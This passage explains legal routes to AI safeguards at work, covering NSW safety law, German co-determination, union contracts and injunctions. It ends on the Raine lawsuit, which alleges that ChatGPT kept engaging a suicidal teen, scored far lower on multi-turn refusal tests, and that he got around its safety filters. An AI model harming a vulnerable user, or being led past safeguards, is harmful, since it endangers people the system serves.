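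The employer then has seven days to ask for a review. If it does, an inspector visits the workplace and confirms, changes or cancels the notice, which has no effect in the meantime. If the employer doesn't ask for a review, it must comply with the notice, and ignoring it is an offence.

An Australian employer therefore can't get its way by staying silent. The employer has to call the inspector, whereas in Sweden a representative who gets no answer has to write to the Authority herself. A rule like Australia's would have made a large difference to CK, who spent years trying to get a proper answer from Dun & Bradstreet.

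The Australian representative needs stronger grounds, however, since she must identify a breach of the law before she can issue a notice. She also can't strengthen the notice later, because the Act lets her make only minor changes, such as correcting an error or clarifying the wording.

Section 85 lets a safety representative direct colleagues to stop work if she has a reasonable concern that the work would expose them to a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. She must consult the employer first unless the danger is too urgent to do so. Workers can also refuse such work without waiting for a representative.

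| Power | When the representative can use it | Who takes a dispute to an outsider | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish demand | She thinks the working environment needs the measure | The representative | Work continues |
| Swedish stop | Immediate and serious danger | The employer | Work stays stopped |
| Australian improvement notice | She reasonably believes someone is breaking the Act | The employer | The notice is suspended |
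| Australian direction to stop work | Serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard | Either side | Work normally stays stopped |

### What "reasonably practicable" means

An Australian employer must protect its workers only "so far as is reasonably practicable". A representative can't use an improvement notice to require more, because an employer that has done everything reasonably practicable isn't breaking the Act.

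Section 18 defines the phrase as what someone can reasonably do after weighing all relevant matters, and lists five of them:

- how likely the hazard or risk is
- how much harm it could cause
- what the employer knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of reducing it
- whether those ways are available and suitable
- what they cost, including whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk"

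The employer considers cost last, after assessing the risk and the ways to reduce it. The word "grossly" also favours workers, because an inspector applying section 18 could require a safeguard even if it cost the hospital slightly more than it benefited the nurses. The arbitrator in the earlier example, who wanted the highest total score, would reject that safeguard.

Suppose the hospital's software often gives nurses only eight hours off between a late shift and an early one, and tired nurses have started making mistakes with needles. The costs below are invented.

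| Demand | Yearly cost | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum rest of 11 hours, which the software already offers as a setting | A$15,000 for extra agency shifts | Reasonably practicable |
| Authority for the senior nurse on each shift to change the schedule | A$5,000 for training | Reasonably practicable |
| A return to schedules drawn up by hand | A$400,000 | Probably not, if cheaper measures remove most of the risk |
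| A forecast that is never wrong about how many patients will arrive | Nobody can build it | Not reasonably practicable |

The test therefore stops a representative from blocking software by making impossible or ruinous demands. Even if the nurses object to automated scheduling itself, the hospital can keep the software unless she can show that no affordable safeguard makes it safe enough.

The limit also changes as knowledge improves. Once a representative has told the hospital in writing that short rest periods are causing injuries, the hospital can't plausibly say it didn't know. So even a refused demand can make the same schedule harder to defend after the next accident. If most developers start to include a minimum-rest setting, a hospital will also find it harder to argue that such a safeguard isn't available.

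### The Digital Work Systems Act in New South Wales

In February 2026 New South Wales became the first Australian state to pass a law specifically on the safety risks of AI and similar systems at work. The Act defines a *digital work system* as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also included "software", but the government's opponents had that word removed because it could have covered email, according to the law firm Mallesons' article *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The definition is still very broad, since even a spreadsheet that divides up shifts by a formula arguably uses an algorithm.

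The Act states that a business's general duty to protect workers includes protecting them from the digital work systems it uses. It adds a specific duty for systems that allocate work. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) lists four risks that a business must consider:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
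- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The business only has to *consider* these risks, but it must also ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way a system allocates work doesn't endanger anyone's health or safety. A hospital could therefore comply without removing every unreasonable metric. It would be at greater legal risk if it had never considered whether its scheduler gave anyone too much work.

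These duties also protect workers who are not conventional employees. The NSW Government expects the law to help delivery riders, warehouse staff and home care workers in particular, according to its *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age*. Many of these workers take their instructions from an app.

### The right to help with an inspection

The most disputed part of the Act gives new powers to union officials who hold a safety entry permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission. If they suspect a breach of safety law, these officials can require the business to give them "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a relevant digital work system.

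Officials could already inspect such systems. SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator, explains in *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* that the only new power is to require help. This matters because an official who opens the hospital's scheduler without help might see only next week's shifts.

In the speech introducing the bill, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks*, the minister said a business can assist by giving the official access to the system or by explaining how it works so that the official "can meaningfully carry out the inspection". The law firm expects this assistance to include data, explanations of the system's logic, and demonstrations of how it allocates or monitors work. The power resembles the right to an explanation, except that a trained official receives the explanation and can compare it with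 the system.

SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* requires the official to give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice before using the power. The official must follow SafeWork NSW's guidelines and can't use the power in a type of workplace until the guidelines cover it. The business doesn't have to help if doing so would break a state or federal law, such as a privacy law. If the two sides disagree about entry, they can call a SafeWork inspector or go to the Industrial Relations Commission.

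A company that refuses to help can be fined up to A$66,770, and an individual up to A$13,310, according to Mallesons. A fine that size would hurt a café but not a large technology company, which might rather pay than reveal how its system works. A ruling from the commission would matter more to such a company than the fine.

### An inspection power that has not started

Parliament passed the Act on 12 February 2026, and it received assent six days later. Only three items in its schedule took effect then, and they allow SafeWork NSW to prepare the guidelines. The new duties and the inspection power will begin on a date the government chooses, at least a month after the guidelines are published.

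By June 2026 SafeWork NSW had not issued them. It planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. The opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next state election, due in March 2027. Union officials may therefore never use the power.

The delay matters less for the duties. Mallesons reports that many commentators think the general duty already covered AI, and SafeWork NSW describes that part of the Act as a clarification. A safety representative in a Sydney hospital can issue an improvement notice about dangerous schedules without waiting for the guidelines. But no union official can yet make the hospital show how the software produced those schedules.

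### The arguments for and against the inspection power

Unions say workers can't deal with a risk they can't see. In a statement published by Medianet (2026), they argued that the Act fills gaps that parliamentary inquiries found, including the psychological risks of automated decisions. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* makes a similar case, pointing out that the powers are tied to safety concerns and don't give unions "free rein" over a company's technology.

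The Business Council of Australia warns in *NSW Government gives unions new digital power to access every workplace* that union officials could read internal emails, payroll files, health records and customer databases. It cites a poll of 1,021 workers and voters in New South Wales, in which 75% were concerned about data breaches and only 5% thought unions should investigate workplace technology. But the council doesn't give the wording of the questions, and people who would rather have an inspector investigate might still prefer a union official to nobody.

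The fear has some basis, because a hospital's scheduling system may well record why nurses took sick leave. Existing law gives some protection, since an official must reasonably suspect that somebody is breaking safety law before entering, and can face a civil penalty for using what he finds for unrelated purposes. The guidelines could add more protection by letting the hospital replace names with codes or demonstrate the software on an invented ward. The official could then check whether the same nurses always get the short rest periods without learning who has been ill.

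Trade secrets are a harder case, because the hospital may have promised the developer to keep the scheduler's workings confidential. Breaking a contract doesn't usually break a statute, so the exception for unlawful assistance might not apply. The hospital could still argue that requiring it to break its promise isn't "reasonable". The guidelines should settle this in advance, or disputes about it could take up much of the commission's time.

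The best objection comes from safety professionals. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Calls for NSW Government to rethink new digital safety laws for workplaces* (2026) argues that the bill treats technology as a "unique hazard" and ignores the real cause, badly designed work. For example, a nurse who gets eight hours' rest is just as tired whether a manager or an algorithm planned her shifts.

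That is a good argument against a separate duty for digital systems, since the general duty already covers the nurse's fatigue. It is less convincing against the inspection power. A representative can ask a manager why she scheduled the shifts that way and compare her answer with what colleagues have noticed, but someone has to examine an algorithm to find out why it produced the same schedule.

The argument may soon move to the national level. An official review of the model law, released in October 2026, recommended stronger worker representation and a national strategy on AI and other new technologies, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) in *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). In November, the ACTU asked a parliamentary committee for a regulator with enforcement powers over AI at work (Sugue, *Unions urge AI workplace protections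 in Senate inquiry*, 2026). If the model law comes to cover the same matters as the New South Wales Act, the state's minister must review whether the Act is still needed.

### What carries over to AI

AI systems that control machines fit safety law best. If a warehouse robot nearly hits someone, a representative can see the danger without knowing how the robot's software works, and can stop the work and demand a sensor.

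Software that manages people usually causes harm more slowly. One shift after eight hours' rest is unlikely to count as an immediate danger, even if a year of such shifts makes a nurse ill. The power to stop work is therefore of little use against most scheduling and monitoring systems, though it can help when one of them leaves a nurse alone with a violent patient. Representatives have to rely on their power to demand changes to address the gradual harms.

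The harm is also harder to notice. If 30 nurses each get one short rest period a month, each might put it down to bad luck, but together they have 360 a year. The representative needs the whole ward's schedules to discover this, and may need to see the software's settings to find the cause. The New South Wales power partly addresses this, but an official must suspect a breach before inspecting. The official may never have grounds to look if workers have no symptoms to report, as when the software discriminates in offering extra shifts.

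Safety representatives' powers are also limited to health and safety, but AI affects other interests too. A representative can easily demand a log that would show whether the scheduler treats people fairly if unfair schedules are making nurses ill, but would find it much harder if the nurses are only annoyed. The New South Wales list of risks includes discrimination and surveillance, but the duty to act on them concerns workers' health and safety. The model Act also requires a hospital to protect patients, but they have no safety representative and can't issue an improvement notice themselves.

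The last difficulty is that safety law mainly puts duties on the employer, who may not control the software. If a representative orders a hospital to add a guard to a machine, the hospital can hire someone to fit it. But if she orders it to add an audit log to scheduling software it rents from an overseas developer, the hospital may have no way to do so. Holding Redlich, another law firm, expects businesses to need their suppliers' help to meet the New South Wales duties. The model Act does impose duties on those who design and supply "plant", which includes machinery and tools, but it is doubtful whether the term covers scheduling software that a hospital uses over the internet.

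The hospital chose the software and is still responsible for its nurses' health. If the developer refuses to add a minimum-rest setting, the hospital can have a manager check each schedule for short gaps between shifts, or switch to another product when the contract ends. But it would have had much more leverage if it had asked for the setting before signing, while the developer still wanted the sale. Safety representatives tend to use their powers after something has gone wrong, whereas works councils and unions can sometimes negotiate safeguards before the employer buys the system.

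## Works councils and union contracts

In many European countries, a firm's employees can elect a *works council*, which has legal rights to information, consultation or joint decision-making. German councils can keep some technology out of the workplace until the employer agrees terms with them. A council at a German hospital could bargain over scheduling software before the hospital starts using it. But German courts have treated this mainly as a right to refuse, and have been reluctant to let a council require technology the employer doesn't want.

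### Consent to monitoring technology in Germany

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The law firm Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that the courts read "intended" to cover any equipment suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer wants it for. In *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied the rule to headsets that let supervisors listen to staff talking to each other, even if the system recorded nothing. Scheduling software that stores who swapped shifts and who turned them down would almost certainly need the council's agreement too.

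Some uses of AI don't require the works council's agreement. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg let a company allow its staff to use ChatGPT without that agreement, because the employees used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did there.

If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints half the members, and a neutral chair has the deciding vote. The committee's ruling counts as an agreement between them. The council's veto therefore lasts only until the committee rules, but the hospital can't lawfully use the software in the meantime. That gives the hospital a good reason to offer the nurses a minimum rest period or a ban on using the scheduler's data to discipline them.

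### Can a council demand technology?

In 1989 the Federal Labour Court held that a council can't use no. 6 to make an employer introduce monitoring technology. The judges reasoned that the rule protects employees' privacy and gives the council's right a "defensive function". A council that asked for monitoring would work against that purpose. The restriction covers only introducing the technology, according to the law firm Luther's *No obvious lack of competence of a conciliation committee* (2021). Once the employer has decided to use it, the council can propose rules for its use and take them to the conciliation committee.

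Disputes about working time led to challenges to the 1989 ruling. Some councils wanted electronic time recording because an exact record of hours benefits people who work unpaid overtime, and some employers refused. In July 2021 a regional court in Hamm sided with one of these councils, reasoning that section 87(1) doesn't separate rights to refuse from rights to propose. Two weeks later the regional court in Munich allowed a conciliation committee on the same question at a media group with about 1,000 staff. It didn't regard the 1989 ruling as settled law, because different judges now sat on the Federal Labour Court. The law firm Noerr objected that a right of initiative would let councils impose both a way of working and its costs on a company.

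The Hamm case came from a residential care home. Its operators had negotiated with the council about electronic time recording, then decided in May 2018 to do without it. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 22/21* (2022) overturned the Hamm decision because a council has no say under section 87 where a statute already settles the matter. The judges found that German safety law, read in line with EU law, already obliged employers to record all working hours, so the council couldn't demand that the operators do so.

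The council lost its case, but employees across Germany gained a duty that protects them whether or not they have a council.

The judges also accepted that a council can take the initiative on how employers record hours under no. 7, which covers health protection where the law leaves the employer a choice of methods. But this council lost on that point too, because it had asked only for an electronic system, and paper records can be enough in some workplaces. L&E Global's *Germany* reports that a Munich court has since confirmed that a council can force an employer to accept rules on how it records hours.

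On the day of the 2022 ruling, the law firm Oppenhoff's *Electronic time recording* (2022) described it as confirming the court's earlier case law. The written reasons are narrower, because they rely on the existing duty to record hours and don't depend on the theory that no. 6 is purely defensive. So it is uncertain whether the judges would still stop a council from demanding monitoring technology that no statute requires.

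### What a council can do about audit logs

An audit log of scheduling software usually also records what people did, such as which manager overrode the software and which nurse refused a Sunday shift. If managers could use the log to monitor staff, the 1989 ruling suggests that the council can't demand it under no. 6. A log of only the software's drafts, with no names, couldn't be used to monitor anyone, but the council couldn't demand it under no. 6 either, because the provision wouldn't apply.

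The council has several better options:

- It can refuse to accept the scheduler until the hospital agrees to keep a log. It doesn't need a right of initiative for this, because the hospital is the one asking for something.
- It can use no. 2, which gives it a say over when shifts start and end and does let it take the initiative. The council could argue that fair rules for the rota include a record of the requests that the software rejected.
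- It can use no. 7 if short rest periods are making nurses ill. After the 2022 ruling, it would be safer to ask for a reliable way of checking rest periods than to insist on one kind of log.
- It can negotiate a right of initiative. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 31/19* (2021) quotes a company's 2010 agreement that obliges the employer to negotiate about problems with its IT systems whenever the council asks.

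The law limits which logs the two sides can agree to, however. In *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected a works agreement under which the employer would permanently record and analyse individual steps of its employees' work. The court considered this a serious intrusion into the employees' personal rights. The hospital's log should therefore record the scheduler's decisions in detail and the nurses' activities as little as possible.

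### The council's expert

Few nurses could tell from a technical description whether a log would be useful. Under a 1987 ruling published by Haufe, a council could bring in an expert on a data processing system if it needed one in the particular case, and it had to agree the details with the employer. Since 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI.

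The employer pays, so the council no longer has to argue about whether it needs an expert. The two sides still have to agree on who the expert is, what she will examine and how much she will charge, and an unwilling employer can delay each decision for weeks. The Act also doesn't define AI, so a hospital could claim that its scheduling software merely follows fixed rules, and the council might need an expert to prove otherwise.

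Employers and unions want to change the law in opposite directions. The law firm Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) reports that co-determination over IT often delays digital projects and that the government has announced talks on reforming it. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German trade union confederation (DGB), calls for new and clear rules on co-determination so that employees benefit from AI. Kuttner's *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!* (2026) proposes requiring employers to introduce AI in stages, from a demonstration to a pilot and only then to general use. That would help a works council that doesn't know which safeguards to ask for until it has seen the software at work.

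### Consultation in France

French employees have less influence over the terms, but they can get a court to stop a project until the employer has consulted them. A company with at least 50 employees must consult its elected committee, the CSE, before it introduces new technology. The committee can call in an expert before giving its opinion, which the employer is free to ignore.

On 14 February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to stop piloting several AI tools until it had finished consulting its committee. The company described the pilot as an experiment, but the court found that employees were already using the tools, so their introduction had begun. The decision is important for software because employers often begin with a pilot, and by the time it ends they may have trained their staff and signed a contract.

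This ruling gave the employees time but no safeguard. The company could switch the same tools back on once the committee had given its opinion. A committee can still use the threat of a suspension to bargain, for example by offering a quick opinion in return for a log. But it normally has only one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. After that, its silence legally counts as a negative opinion and the employer may proceed.

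### Rights for platform workers

Many couriers and drivers who get their assignments from an app have neither a works council nor a union. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives them individual rights that go further than the GDPR rights the Amsterdam drivers relied on. A platform must explain decisions that an automated system made or supported, so it can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve them.

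Only a person may decide to suspend or close a courier's account. If a platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons. She can ask it to review the decision, and it must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

The directive also lets platform workers' representatives use an expert of their choice when the platform consults them about its automated systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. Unlike German works councils, the representatives don't need the company to approve the person they choose. But the platform only has to consult them, and they can't force it to adopt the expert's recommendations.

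Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has done this, so a courier whose government is late has only the GDPR and existing national law to rely on. The EU may later extend similar rules to ordinary employees. The German industry association Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026) tells employers to look ahead to an EU initiative on algorithmic management at work.

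### What American union contracts contain

American workplaces have no equivalent of the German works council, so employees who want safeguards usually depend on a union contract. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, asked 1,634 union members about their contracts in January and February 2025. 38% said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or surveillance, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026).

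The most common clause, which 23% of members reported, required the employer to notify workers before introducing new tracking tools. Among members, 18% said their employer had to explain how it would use the data, and 12% had a right to correct it. Few members reported three or more clauses.

Another 42% didn't know what their contract contained. About two-thirds of those who gave a definite answer reported a clause, so the real share of contracts with one could be well above 38%. It could also be lower, since some members may have misremembered and nobody checked their answers against the contracts.

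Members who reported a clause were more likely to say that they understood the tracking tools and had a say in how their employer used technology. The clauses may not have caused this difference, because an active union could both win more clauses and keep its members better informed.

Clauses on notice, explanation, access and correction were associated with a stronger sense of influence among members, but a right to dispute decisions was not. This is surprising because that right is the closest of these to a power to demand safeguards. Perhaps only people who have suffered a bad decision think about it. About a quarter of all members said they understood the tools but had no meaningful input into workplace technology.

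The survey also found clauses more often in older contracts. Among members whose union last negotiated in 2021 or earlier, 51% reported a clause, compared with 23% for 2022 and 36% for 2024 or 2025. So unions were bargaining over tracking software well before ChatGPT appeared. But an old clause on cameras or keystroke logging may not cover a chatbot that drafts a nurse's performance review.

Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a clause, and so were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions. Both differences remained after Hertel-Fernandez allowed for the industry, the union and the members' backgrounds. They are only correlations, but they fit the earlier argument that a demand is more effective when the other side believes the threat behind it.

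### How screenwriters and actors got their terms

Hollywood's unions won limits on the use of AI as well as notice of it. After long strikes in 2023, film and television writers won a contract that barred studios from making them use AI and required studios to tell them if any material they were given was AI-generated. Actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them. The Center for American Progress judged that the two agreements removed much of the threat from AI "for now".

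The actors' consent clause lets each actor veto a replica, so a studio that wants one has to offer enough to persuade the actor. The writers' disclosure clause is an ordinary safeguard. It is useful because a writer can't tell from reading a scene whether a person wrote it, and she may want to charge more for repairing a bad machine draft.

Other film workers have built on these terms. IATSE Local 891 represents about 10,000 artists and technicians in British Columbia and the Yukon. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that the union's contract defines terms such as machine learning and generative AI, and requires employers to consult the union before they deploy an AI tool. The contract also protects members from liability if a tool they have to use infringes copyright. The union's representative, Crystal Braunwarth, says the wording "holds up" but needs a revamp.

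Film workers had two advantages over nurses. A film strike stops a production without risking anyone's life, and a studio needs particular actors whose faces it can't replace. A union of hospital clerks probably couldn't win the same terms by the same means.

### Employers who refuse

Braunwarth told Phan Nay that employers across British Columbia were refusing to bargain over AI because "it's moving too fast". One example is the British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT), a public college. The union for its faculty and staff, which has 1,800 members, made three proposals in the talks that began in October 2025:

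- add AI to the contract's existing terms on technological change, with principles to prevent harm to employees
- set up a joint committee on AI
- make the college disclose any AI surveillance or tracking, and have a person review AI decisions on hiring and discipline

The college rejected all three proposals. Chris Hudson, one of its vice-presidents, said the pace of change made it impractical to agree on wording, and that the college already had an AI council. The union wasn't convinced, but AI was not its top priority, so it dropped the proposals and settled in May 2026. The province's teachers asked only for a committee to discuss AI, and their union says the employer wouldn't even talk about it.

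Rapid change in AI is a reasonable argument against a contract clause that names a product or bans a technique. It is a poor argument against requiring human review of dismissals, because that requirement means the same thing whichever model recommended the dismissal. It is weaker still as an argument against a joint committee, since people set up committees to deal with matters they can't settle in advance.

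More than 6,100 clerical, technical and other administrative staff at the University of Toronto were ready to strike on the day students returned in the autumn of 2026, mainly over job security. In *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, Wexler (2026) reports that their new contract came with a letter of intent on AI, which recognises the need to protect employees' data and to have human judgement in the review of employment decisions. The letter also covers training and the monitoring of how AI affects administrative work. A member of the bargaining team called it "the first point on the board", though it contains no outright protection against AI agents or chatbots.

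Ontario's hospital workers can't legally strike. If talks fail, arbitrators write the contract, so the union has a right to a ruling, which the nurses in the hospital example might want. In 2026 the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) went to arbitration for 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. It asked for notice whenever a hospital anticipated using AI, which is one of the mildest safeguards.

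On 17 August the three arbitrators turned down the union's proposal on AI. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), they thought the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI-related changes. The union had raised about 20 issues besides pay, including AI.

The reasoning may help OPSEU later, since a hospital will find it hard to argue that the article has nothing to do with AI. But clauses on technological change usually concern effects on jobs, so a tool that only monitors staff might fall outside them. Ontario's arbitrators generally try to reproduce the contract the two sides would have reached by free bargaining. If employers elsewhere refuse AI clauses, arbitrators have few to copy, and their rulings become another reason for employers to refuse.

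The Canadian Union of Public Employees advises its local branches to review the whole contract and add protections over several rounds of bargaining, rather than rely on one AI clause. The union's demands include a full explanation of any decision AI makes about a worker and a ban on using AI in discipline or dismissal.

### When an American employer has to bargain

The National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private employers, requires a company with a union to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions. The 1935 Act doesn't mention AI, so whether this duty applies depends on what the employer wants to do with an AI system. The answers below are for the hospital example.

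| What the hospital plans | Does it have to bargain? |
|---|---|
| Software that assigns shifts | Probably, because it affects working hours |
| Hidden monitoring that could lead to discipline | Yes, since the labour board ruled in 1997 that hidden cameras are a matter for bargaining |
| AI that replaces a whole department | Perhaps only over the effects, such as severance pay |
| A forecast of patient numbers that only the finance office sees | Probably not |

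An existing contract can change these answers if the union has already agreed to let management make decisions about technology on its own. Where the duty to bargain applies, the hospital must bargain before it installs the software. The union can also request information it needs for bargaining, such as the rules the scheduler uses to rank nurses. The union doesn't have to suspect a breach of safety law first, unlike the union officials covered by the New South Wales inspection power.

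But the Act doesn't oblige either side to agree. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the hospital can usually go ahead on the terms of its last offer. The nurses therefore have a right to an answer and to strike, but nobody will rule on whether their request for a log was reasonable.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, argues that workers are best placed to know which protections they need and that unions enable them to win those protections. It calls for Congress to pass bills such as the PRO Act, which would send a new union's first contract to binding arbitration if bargaining and mediation failed. This would give some American workers a right to a ruling for the first time. The Ontario decision suggests that these workers shouldn't count on arbitrators to write AI clauses unless the law also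 specified what arbitrators must consider.

Some unions have turned to state legislatures. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026) reported that unions pressed him in September 2026 to sign new protections for workers.

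### Who is left out

Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. The industries where workers report the most tracking are also not the ones where union members report the most contract clauses about it. Automated systems often monitor retail and warehouse workers, for example, but the Washington Center for Equitable Growth found that union members reported such clauses much more often in finance and information.

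The American privacy group EPIC warns in *Who's Got the Power* (2026) that employers can use workplace data to predict and discourage union organising, and that federal law offers little protection against this. Surveys of union organisers found that employers had used automated management or surveillance tools against 32% of union election campaigns between 2016 and 2021, up from 14% around 2000.

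Only 9% of eligible German workplaces had a works council in 2019, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit*. A much larger share of employees have a council, because big firms usually have one, but the staff of a small private clinic probably don't. Councils generally don't cover freelancers either. The Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the German states, asked the government to include in the system people who work much like employees without being employed.

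Even a strong works council or union negotiates only for the people it represents. At a hospital, that leaves out patients and job applicants rejected by the hospital's software.

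## Court orders that require safeguards

Patients and rejected job applicants can go to court without a union or a works council. Most people who win a lawsuit get money, and the system stays as it was unless the company decides that changing it is cheaper than paying again. A claimant who wants a safeguard has to ask for an *injunction*, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and can face heavy fines.

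The best-known request of this kind came from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI for compensation and a list of safeguards, and dozens of similar suits followed. By early December 2026, no court was known to have ordered OpenAI to install any of the safeguards, although the company had introduced versions of several.

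### Orders to stop and orders to act

A *prohibitory* injunction orders someone to stop doing something, and a *mandatory* one orders them to act. In the hospital example, a judge could forbid the hospital to use its scheduling software or order it to add an audit log. The ban is easier to write and to enforce, since the nurses would notice at once if the hospital started using the software again. If the judge ordered the hospital to add "an adequate log", the parties would argue about what "adequate" means.

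The English case *Redland Bricks v Morris* (1969) shows why judges hesitate to order safeguards. A brick company's clay pits had made a neighbouring market garden slip, and a judge ordered the company to take "all necessary steps" to restore support to the land. The House of Lords cancelled the order, partly because it didn't specify what the company had to build. The work could also have cost more than the garden was worth.

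In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making branch open until its lease ran out. Lord Hoffmann distinguished between orders to achieve a result, which a judge can check once, and orders to carry on an activity, which may bring the two sides back to court repeatedly.

In Hoffmann's sense, publishing a warning is a result, while refusing dangerous requests is an activity, because the company has to keep doing it in every conversation and with every new model. A judge can appoint an independent monitor to check that the company keeps refusing, as American judges have done with orders against prisons and police departments, but somebody has to pay the monitor and settle disputes about the monitor's reports.

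Mandatory orders can also take longer to have an effect. In California, a company that appeals a mandatory order normally doesn't have to obey it until the appeal is over, whereas a prohibitory injunction normally stays in force during an appeal.

### Naming the missing safeguard

Under product liability law in many American states, someone who blames a product's design must show that the manufacturer could have used a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. A carpenter hurt by a saw might point to a blade guard. With a chatbot, the alternative usually adds a safeguard, so the claimant describes from the start what she wants the company to build.

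California law is easier on claimants. They can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Under the second test, once claimants show that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to justify it. A jury still considers whether a safer design was feasible. Adam Raine's parents rely on both tests in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025).

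The plaintiffs' best evidence that a safer design was feasible comes from OpenAI's own practices. They allege that from July 2022 to May 2024 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, and that OpenAI loosened this rule in May 2024 and again two months before Adam died. ChatGPT also kept refusing to reproduce copyrighted books. OpenAI would struggle to argue that a safeguard was impossible if it had used that safeguard before and still used a similar one to protect publishers.

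It is less certain that the safeguard would have worked. According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. They also say the software scored the last image he uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk. A rule that relied on this software could have stopped him talking to ChatGPT months earlier, but might have missed the most urgent moment.

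OpenAI's tests may have hidden the problem. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, reportedly scored 100% on refusing to give self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time. It scored 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation, according to the *First Amended Complaint*.

A jury would also have to consider how the alternative design would harm other users. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would turn away people bereaved by suicide and people who have nobody else to talk to. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it isn't human and directing the user to a crisis line or someone they trust. This is close to a refusal, but the chatbot could do it without ending the conversation. The parents and the clinicians may therefore want different safeguards, and a judge would have to choose between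 them.

### What the Raines want the court to order

The Raines ask for eight things. Only the one about marketing is clearly prohibitory.

| Safeguard | How a court could check it |
|---|---|
| Verify users' ages | Try to open accounts with a false age |
| Require parents' consent for minors, and give parents controls | Open test accounts for children |
| End conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm | Run test conversations |
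| Report a minor's suicidal thoughts to the parents | Run test conversations from a child's account |
| Refuse requests for such methods in a way that nobody can get around | Impossible to prove, since someone may find a new trick tomorrow |
| Warn users about psychological dependency | Look at the app |
| Stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures | Look at the advertisements |
| Submit to an independent monitor's audit every quarter | Read the monitor's reports |

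The demand for refusals that "cannot be circumvented" sets an absolute standard, as would a demand for a scheduler that never gives anyone an unwanted shift. OpenAI would be in contempt if even one user got around the refusals. A judge could instead set a measurable target, such as requiring ChatGPT to refuse in at least 99% of 1,000 long test conversations, which the monitor would rewrite every quarter. At a pass rate of 73.5%, GPT-4o would have failed 265 of them. The monitor would also have to keep the conversations secret, or OpenAI could train its models to pass that test.

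The Raines are asking for these safeguards under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private individuals sue only if they have lost money or property. Their right to ask may therefore depend on the monthly subscription Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus, which his parents want refunded. The family of someone who used the free version might find it harder to get the same order. A judge decides claims under this law without a jury, so the Raines could win damages from a jury and still not get the safeguards.

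They also want OpenAI to delete any models and training data built from conversations that Adam and other minors had without appropriate safeguards. Removing a few conversations from a finished model may not be technically possible, in which case OpenAI would have to withdraw the model. That part of the suit is closer to a veto than to a demand for a safeguard.

### OpenAI's defence

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, responding in court in November 2025, called Adam's death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of use and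 disguised his intentions to get around its safety filters.

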